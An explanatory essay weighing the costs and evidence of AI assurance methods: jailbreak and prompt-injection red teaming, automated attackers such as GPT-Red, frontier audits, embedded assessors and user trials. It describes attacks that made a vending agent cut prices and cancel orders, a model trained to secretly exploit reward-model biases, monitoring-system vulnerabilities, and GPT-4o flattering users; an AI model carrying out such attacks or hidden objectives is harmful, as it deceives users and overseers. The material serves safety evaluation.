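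But the expert's attacks nearly always did well in the domains where random attacks did well (the correlation was 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively. The experiment gave the expert little room to find different ones, since the attacks had to use the same 67 techniques and be spread evenly across 23 basic strategies. Someone free to invent a new technique might have added more. On the two strongest models, the expert's attacks had a higher average success rate than the random ones, but none was a universal jailbreak.

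The 385 jailbreaks on Grok also share a small set of parts, so they represent fewer than 385 distinct findings, and one good filter on the model's answers might stop most of them. The expert's jailbreaks were more likely to work in three or more domains. That result is more useful to someone repairing the model, because jailbreaks that work across several domains show where a general repair is needed.

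### When the scorer is wrong

FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if three automated scorers agreed. To check them, members of its red team read 600 answers. The scorers had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

Even a false-alarm rate of 2.3% creates a lot of work when real successes are rare. Suppose the shop sends its agent 10,000 hostile emails and 50 of them work. A scorer with FAR.AI's error rates would catch 38 of the 50 and also flag about 229 failures, so only one flagged email in seven would be a real success. Reading all 267 at five minutes each would take 22 hours and cost $2,670 at the firm's rate, and the scorer would still have missed 12 successes. For thefts, the shop can avoid most of this work by checking the test account's balance, which shows whether the attack worked. It has no such check for an email that gets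 the agent to paraphrase another customer's private details.

With FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a few false alarms can't make a failed attack count as a universal jailbreak. But if the scorers overlook 23.6% of successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests will register at about 69% and fail to qualify. The counts of 63 and 18 are therefore probably too low.

In biology, the scorers missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack might have scored only 67%. This casts limited doubt on the finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini had no universal jailbreaks there, because the misses can't be spread evenly across attacks. The scorers also missed 27% of successful explosives jailbreaks, yet plenty of explosives attacks passed the threshold, as did ten biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3.

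The check is less informative about Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models resisted the attacks. The researchers read 200 answers from the two companies' earlier models and found no real jailbreaks, so they could not measure how many jailbreaks the scorers would miss.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When the reviewers took a second, blind look at the 84 answers on which humans and software disagreed, they overturned the first human verdict on 18. A team that checks its scoring software against one person's labels may therefore mistake that person's errors for the software's.

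### What a developer's budget buys

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. One A100e GPU hour is the amount of computing that an A100, an Nvidia chip released in 2020, does in an hour, so a single A100 would need about 80 years to do the work. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost, but it would be about $1.05 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. That estimate falls to $700,000 at $1 an hour and rises to $1.75 million at $2.50.

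OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, the attacker completed none. OpenAI doesn't report how many distinct jailbreaks the search found, so outsiders can't work out the cost per finding.

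The search didn't find every fault. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their own testing, often within hours. OpenAI repaired the ones they reported, and the institute expects to find more like them. The comparison somewhat favours the testers, who could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this access. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models. If both figures are right, access to the safeguards may have saved the testers more time than a faster computer would have.

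FAR.AI found no successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cheap random search and its expert's ready-made attacks, even though skilled testers with inside information had repeatedly broken the model.

OpenAI has also trained a model solely to attack other models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how this attacker practised against a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for each successful attack, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. The training took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs for refining a model after its initial training, so it was not a cheap substitute for human red teamers.

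One of its targets, an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, closely resembles the refund agent. GPT‑Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. It then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. A reviewer using a checklist would have identified all three as risks, but the attack proved that the real system was vulnerable to them.

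The shop can't hire GPT‑Red, because OpenAI keeps it in-house. It can still benefit by renting a model that trained against it. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that about 3.8% of a stronger set still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, a thief who sent 100 emails would get at least one through with a probability of

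1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

which is a good reason to limit how many emails one sender can have answered.

The success rate of prompt injection attacks varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, that allowed up to 15 attacks. The attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. The shop can read such a comparison for free before signing a contract.

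### A three-hour run and its 85%

Most companies will buy their automation from a vendor. Dreadnode, a security company, built an agent that takes instructions in plain language, then chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the results and writes the report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test of the agent on Meta's Llama Scout model. One operator gave the agent 68 harmful goals and wrote no code. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks and reported a success rate of 85%.

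The detailed results show a success rate below 85%. The scorer classed 401 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of the 674 attacks, or 62.5% with the partial ones included. The 85% figure matches the report's 573 "findings" divided by 674. Since only 421 attacks succeeded even partly, the other 152 findings must be refusals. The report also rates 152 findings as low in severity.

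The same language model wrote the attacks and judged them, so a blind spot in that model could affect both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can overestimate severity, and their software lets a person correct the verdicts. But reading the 573 findings at five minutes each would take 48 hours, 16 times as long as the run. The 232 findings rated critical came from only 68 goals, so many of them must be repeats.

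Llama Scout, a mid-size model from April 2025, was a fairly easy target, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* warns that the result is little evidence of how the strongest current models would fare. Dheekonda told the publication that nobody had formally compared the agent with human experts, and that skilled people still do better on new kinds of target and on attacks that depend heavily on context. The agent also sometimes refuses to help, because the model that runs it mistakes a legitimate test for a real attack. A customer could misread the resulting gap in the report as a sign that the tests found no problems.

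The run is good evidence that one person can now launch hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. In their paper's subtitle, Dheekonda and colleagues describe a reduction "from weeks to hours". This is believable for setting up and running the attacks, although they say that a full assessment still takes days.

### People against software

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks, also from Dreadnode, is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles, most of which involved making a language model reveal a secret. People who used automation on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. Successful manual attacks were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for successful automated ones.

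Several things besides automation could explain the gap. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who quits after three messages, whose session counts as a manual failure. The researchers also used the number of messages to sort the sessions, labelling those with ten or fewer as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight, so the comparison is partly one of persistence. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people rarely automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in minutes, so they use automation more on hard puzzles, and this may exaggerate its advantage on the hardest ones.

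OpenAI reports a much wider gap. GPT‑Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios, while human red teamers did so in 13%. OpenAI ran this test on its own product and doesn't report how many people took part or how long they tried.

People did better than automated attacks in a contest reported in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against both automated attacks and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. The automated attacks broke most of the defences, while the contestants together broke all of them.

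These results can all be correct because they count different things. The puzzle study asked how often an individual succeeded, while the contest asked whether anyone did. Suppose each of 500 people has only a 1% chance of breaking a particular defence. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

so a crowd can beat a program that would beat nearly every member of it. The crowd also brings 500 different ideas, while a program that makes 500 attempts may be varying one. And "automated" covers very different tools. In the puzzle study it often meant a script that someone had written to carry out their own idea. GPT‑Red came later than the contest, and no published contest has yet matched it against a crowd of that size.

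The sponsor's prizes came to at most $40 per person, or $8 an hour if everyone spent five hours. Paying 500 people the California office wage for those hours would cost a company about $65,000.

Hourly costs for automated testing are available mainly for penetration testing, a related field in which testers try to break into computer systems with permission. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent and human professionals test a university's network. Two versions of the agent cost about $18 and $59 an hour to run. Many faults in ordinary computer networks are known errors in software or settings that a program can recognise, so these figures don't show what it would cost to find ways of persuading an AI refund agent to pay a thief.

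Mulla and colleagues recommend using people to come up with ideas and software to try the variations. Their figures don't clearly support this. People who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. But many in the mixed group may have started by hand, got stuck and turned to automation because the puzzle was hard, which would lower the group's score even if mixing helped. A fair test would randomly assign people to one approach, give everyone the same puzzles and budget, and count the distinct faults each group found.

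## Audits and assessors working inside the developer

To find out whether the shop's clerk opens the delivery record before approving a large refund, an auditor would check the shop's logs and the clerk's habits. Sending ten thousand hostile emails would not reveal this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information and would examine a company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment more narrowly, as evaluations of models that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them, so a company could meet this definition without showing assessors how it makes decisions.

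### From a claim to the evidence for it

Suppose the shop's manager tells a bank that a person checks every refund above $100. A red team would send false claims and see whether one got through. An auditor would pick 30 large refunds at random from last month's log and look up whether the clerk opened the delivery record before approving each one. If the clerk skips this step one time in ten, the chance that all 30 look fine is

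0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so the auditor would almost certainly notice. The next step is to ask the clerk why, and to ask the manager who decided what the agent's summary should contain. At ten minutes per refund, the sample takes five hours and costs $600 at the red-teaming firm's rate of $120 an hour.

Like the shop's benchmark of old emails, a small random sample will usually miss a rare fault. It wouldn't include the email that makes the agent pay $90 to a stranger, because nobody has sent that email yet.

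Records are also useful when people's own accounts are unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's index of test results showed its models improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate was about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

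METR also identified a problem that red teaming the model could not have revealed. It compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

An auditor can find that a developer's argument is weak without finding a fault in the system itself. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the catastrophic risk from models automating research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, then wrote a second review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Most of the work in a review like this is reading documents and asking questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated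 R&D" section* (2026) lists the material the reviewers had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Audits often include red teaming. Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited amount in the lightest audits and extensive, targeted attacks in the next level up. In the most demanding audits, red teamers would also attack the equipment that the auditors use to verify the company's claims. The number of hours an audit spends on attacks therefore matters when comparing it with a red-teaming exercise.

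Brundage and colleagues worry most about an audit that is right about the part it covers but misleading about the company. An auditor may examine the safest product but not a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. It may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Or parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. The shop faces this last problem whenever it relies on an audit of the model it rents, because the auditor never saw the shop's instructions, database login or clerk.

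### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
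| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
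| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company's staff say, and would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares written policies with what people did. That is enough to catch mistakes and sloppiness, but not a company determined to deceive. Level 4 borrows from arms control and might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China.

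Higher audit levels also require larger teams. One organisation or a small team can do a level 1 audit. Level 2 requires an accredited organisation, which may bring in specialists in fields such as biology or computer security but is responsible for the whole audit. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and payment from someone other than the developer. Level 4 would probably require governments to take part.

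At $120 an hour, $300,000 pays for 2,500 hours, enough for four people to work full-time for almost 16 weeks. The same amount would pay for the shop's $12,000 week of red teaming 25 times. The developer's staff must also spend time finding documents, answering questions and sitting for interviews.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable. They counted METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. For that review, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. They recommended level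 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

Practice has moved roughly in that direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR had about 11 weeks. It received data on training and computing and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. That is close to level 2 in time and access, but METR mostly asked about the pace of progress and did not examine the whole company.

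An audit at any level goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion tied to stated conditions, such as a model version and a safety configuration, and withdrawn or downgraded when those conditions change. They suggest checking governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using software to watch for changes in the model's behaviour. The shop can apply the same idea for free by comparing the version named in a developer's audit summary with the version it is renting.

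### Assessors with a desk at the company

In 2026 some outside assessors began working inside AI companies. Such an assessment can be small. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and gave the company a 61-page internal report.

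If both researchers worked 40 hours a week, the pilot took 240 hours, which would cost $28,800 at $120 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit, but the pilot covered only one system, and the figure leaves out the time of the OpenAI staff who accompanied the researchers on site. It also leaves out a retest, because the two organisations hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs. METR lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems. Both exercises used red teaming methods, but they depended on access that outsiders rarely get.

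Anthropic went further in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

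METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If METR's six employees each worked 2,000 hours a year at Anthropic, their time would cost $1.44 million at the shop's rate of $120 an hour.

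OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 3,840 hours, or $460,000 at $120 an hour. The team is assessing four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
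- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Of the four claims, only the second can be checked mainly by red teaming. The first requires training records, the third requires logs of what the models did at work, and the fourth requires a test of whether the monitoring would detect a problem. An assessor who can only send messages to a finished model could do little to check these three.

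The other assessors have different jobs. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and intends to return for about eight more in early 2027. Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

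Critics objected that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

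Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots. That is plausible, since assessors would learn how employees work fastest from the employees themselves. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap if the arrangement is meant to serve as an audit. The main advantage of level 2 over level 1 is that it compares policy with practice, and deeper access to a training run doesn't replace that comparison.

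### Searching for a concealed objective

Most audits can't show how many faults the auditors missed, because nobody knows the total. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a fault themselves. The fault involved reward models, which are software that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers used invented documents to teach a language model that reward models have certain odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that the training hadn't rewarded, so it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

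Four teams then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

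If a team of four worked eight hours a day, its investigation took 96 hours of work and would cost $11,520 at $120 an hour, slightly less than the shop's week of red teaming. So white-box access can make an otherwise very difficult search affordable. But only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may also have been less skilled or less lucky, so the comparison can't establish how much the access mattered. The task was also easier than a real one because the training data contained documents that openly described the preferences. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in the data.

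Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Someone who ran four independent investigations would have a

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

chance of getting at least one correct answer. This suggests that part of the difficulty is recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

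An auditor would need 22 independent runs to be 95% sure of at least one correct investigation. If each run costs $50 in computing and produces a report that takes half an hour to read, the computing would cost $1,100 and the reading, at $120 an hour, would cost $1,320. Confirming which report was right would cost extra. An agent can make an audit much cheaper, but paying someone who can judge its reports remains a large part of the cost.

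Stronger models have appeared since then and would probably succeed more often. Auditors already depend on them, despite being unhappy with the results. Outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

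### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires a more modest examination. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider will need a conformity assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the provider can carry out the assessment itself, without an independent auditor, but some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features need an outside body to do it. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

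When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value.

A company pays much more if it lacks a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, estimated that a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Several products can share one system, so the cost per product depends heavily on how many a company sells.

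These estimates predate the final text of the Act and can't be compared directly with the price of a frontier audit. A conformity assessment checks one product against a known list of requirements, while Brundage and colleagues estimate the price of examining a company whose models can do thousands of things and whose riskiest system may not be on sale.

### Who pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts concealed fraud for years despite regular audits. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract.

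In other fields, a common safeguard is to limit any one client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. This limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying the same amount would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

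Brundage and colleagues also list other sources of payment: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that use the models. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, though they have little reason to look for harms that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and they don't recommend one.

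METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, so it doesn't depend on fees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. But a company can influence an assessor without paying it. The companies METR evaluates still give it free access to their models and free use of them, and it can't do the work if a company stops cooperating. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessment team and choose which employees they speak to.

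To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an oversight body that inspects auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Finally, they propose that auditors who are refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This last remedy doesn't need a new law, but the auditor must be independent enough to risk displeasing the company.

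### What readers don't get to see

Redaction limits how far outsiders can check an audit. Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions about the pace of research, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster.

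McCandlish's argument has some force, because a fact that helps outsiders judge a risk may also help a competitor create it. The terms of redaction therefore matter a lot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR and Redwood had weaker terms in their summer pilot, since they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

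Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Someone outside the management team could then check the evidence, though readers of the summary couldn't.

Companies also worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. To guard against leaks in the summer pilot, OpenAI gave the researchers devices that never left the building. This protects secrets but makes the work slower and less private.

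### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI at the end of 2025. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff. Unless it has grown since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI for one assessment are 30% to 40% of its staff.

The proposed remedies are to train and accredit more auditors, recruit academic researchers part-time, and let large professional firms hire small specialist ones for work they can't do themselves. Compulsory audits would create demand for these auditors, but if audits become compulsory before there are enough auditors, companies will buy quick and shallow ones. Brundage and colleagues want regular public counts of how many good audits the field can supply, so that governments can set requirements to match.

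The shortage affects the shop much less. An outside bookkeeper can compare 30 refunds with 30 delivery records and ask the clerk what "eligible" means without knowing anything about neural networks.

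## Trials with users, field tests and incident review

An auditor can establish that the clerk skipped the delivery record on some of last month's refunds. That doesn't prove the agent's summaries were the cause, because the clerk may have skipped it just as often before the shop started using the agent. To find out, the shop has to compare people who see the summaries with people who don't.

### Controlled trials

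Suppose the shop hires ten temporary workers for an afternoon. Each judges 30 old refund claims, half of which the shop has altered so that the delivery record contradicts them. Five of the workers, chosen at random, also see the agent's summaries. If those five approve 15 of their 75 false claims and the other five approve four of theirs, the summaries are probably making people careless, unless most of the extra approvals come from one worker.

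At five minutes per claim, the judging takes 25 hours and costs about $650 at California's wage for office staff. Someone who knows statistics might need two days to plan the trial and analyse the results. Paying for those two days at the red-teaming firm's rate brings the total to about $2,600.

Researchers use the same design to find out whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory skills involved in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety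 classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked the AI tools.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks, which included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

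A trial like this needs biologists, a statistician, a secure laboratory and an ethics board's approval. Hong and colleagues don't publish the cost. Participants attended 37 sessions each on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At California's wage for office staff, their pay alone would come to about $587,000. The paper appeared almost eight months after the first session.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

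Leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so the result needs explaining. Experts write those tests using the right technical terms, and experts who use a model can usually tell when an answer is wrong. Novices may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants with model access requested the correct materials about as often as those without. Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for analysis, but heavier users did no better at growing cells.

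The trial is good evidence against AI having a very large effect on novices' success, but it leaves room for a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all five tasks together suggests that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

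The results also apply only to the models people used, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper came out. Newer models may no longer make the mistakes with DNA sequences that held people back, and novices may have become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Finding out about today's models means paying for another trial, which will also be out of date when it is published.

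### Limited release with observation

In a limited or staged release, a company gives the real system to a few users first. It decides beforehand what to record and what would make it stop the release, and expands access only if the results are good. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to certain customers, as a research preview. Anthropic could therefore draw on real use in a risk report on the model, where it wrote that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task.

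Anthropic ran a much smaller field test in its own offices, where an AI agent called Claudius manages the vending machines. Employees send it requests and haggle over prices, while people review its purchases and step in when it gets stuck. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, one employee tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying that it had already agreed to a discount. Such scams were common at first, so the testers added a second AI agent to act as Claudius's chief executive. The refund agent could easily fall for the same trick. But Anthropic's employees know a lot about AI and may enjoy outwitting it, so they aren't typical customers.

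The shop needs a clerk to check the outcomes and a manager who is willing to switch the agent off. If the shop starts with 100 of its 2,000 weekly emails and the clerk spends five minutes checking each outcome, the checks take a little over eight hours a week and cost $216.

Starting small limits the damage while a fault goes unnoticed. If the agent pays out wrongly on one email in 100 and the accountant takes four weeks to notice, the shop will make 80 wrong payments at full volume but only four at 100 emails a week. The disadvantage is that rare faults take longer to appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one email in 1,000, the agent must handle about 3,000 emails:

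1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

That takes a week and a half at full volume, but 30 weeks at 100 emails a week. A sensible compromise is to increase the volume every week or two and keep the $100 limit throughout.

Observing real use also helps a company judge its earlier tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. This is surprising because people usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

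A company that relied on these tests alone might have spent money fixing behaviour that was rarer in practice than in the tests. The scores were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test results also tended to behave better in real use.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users excessively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

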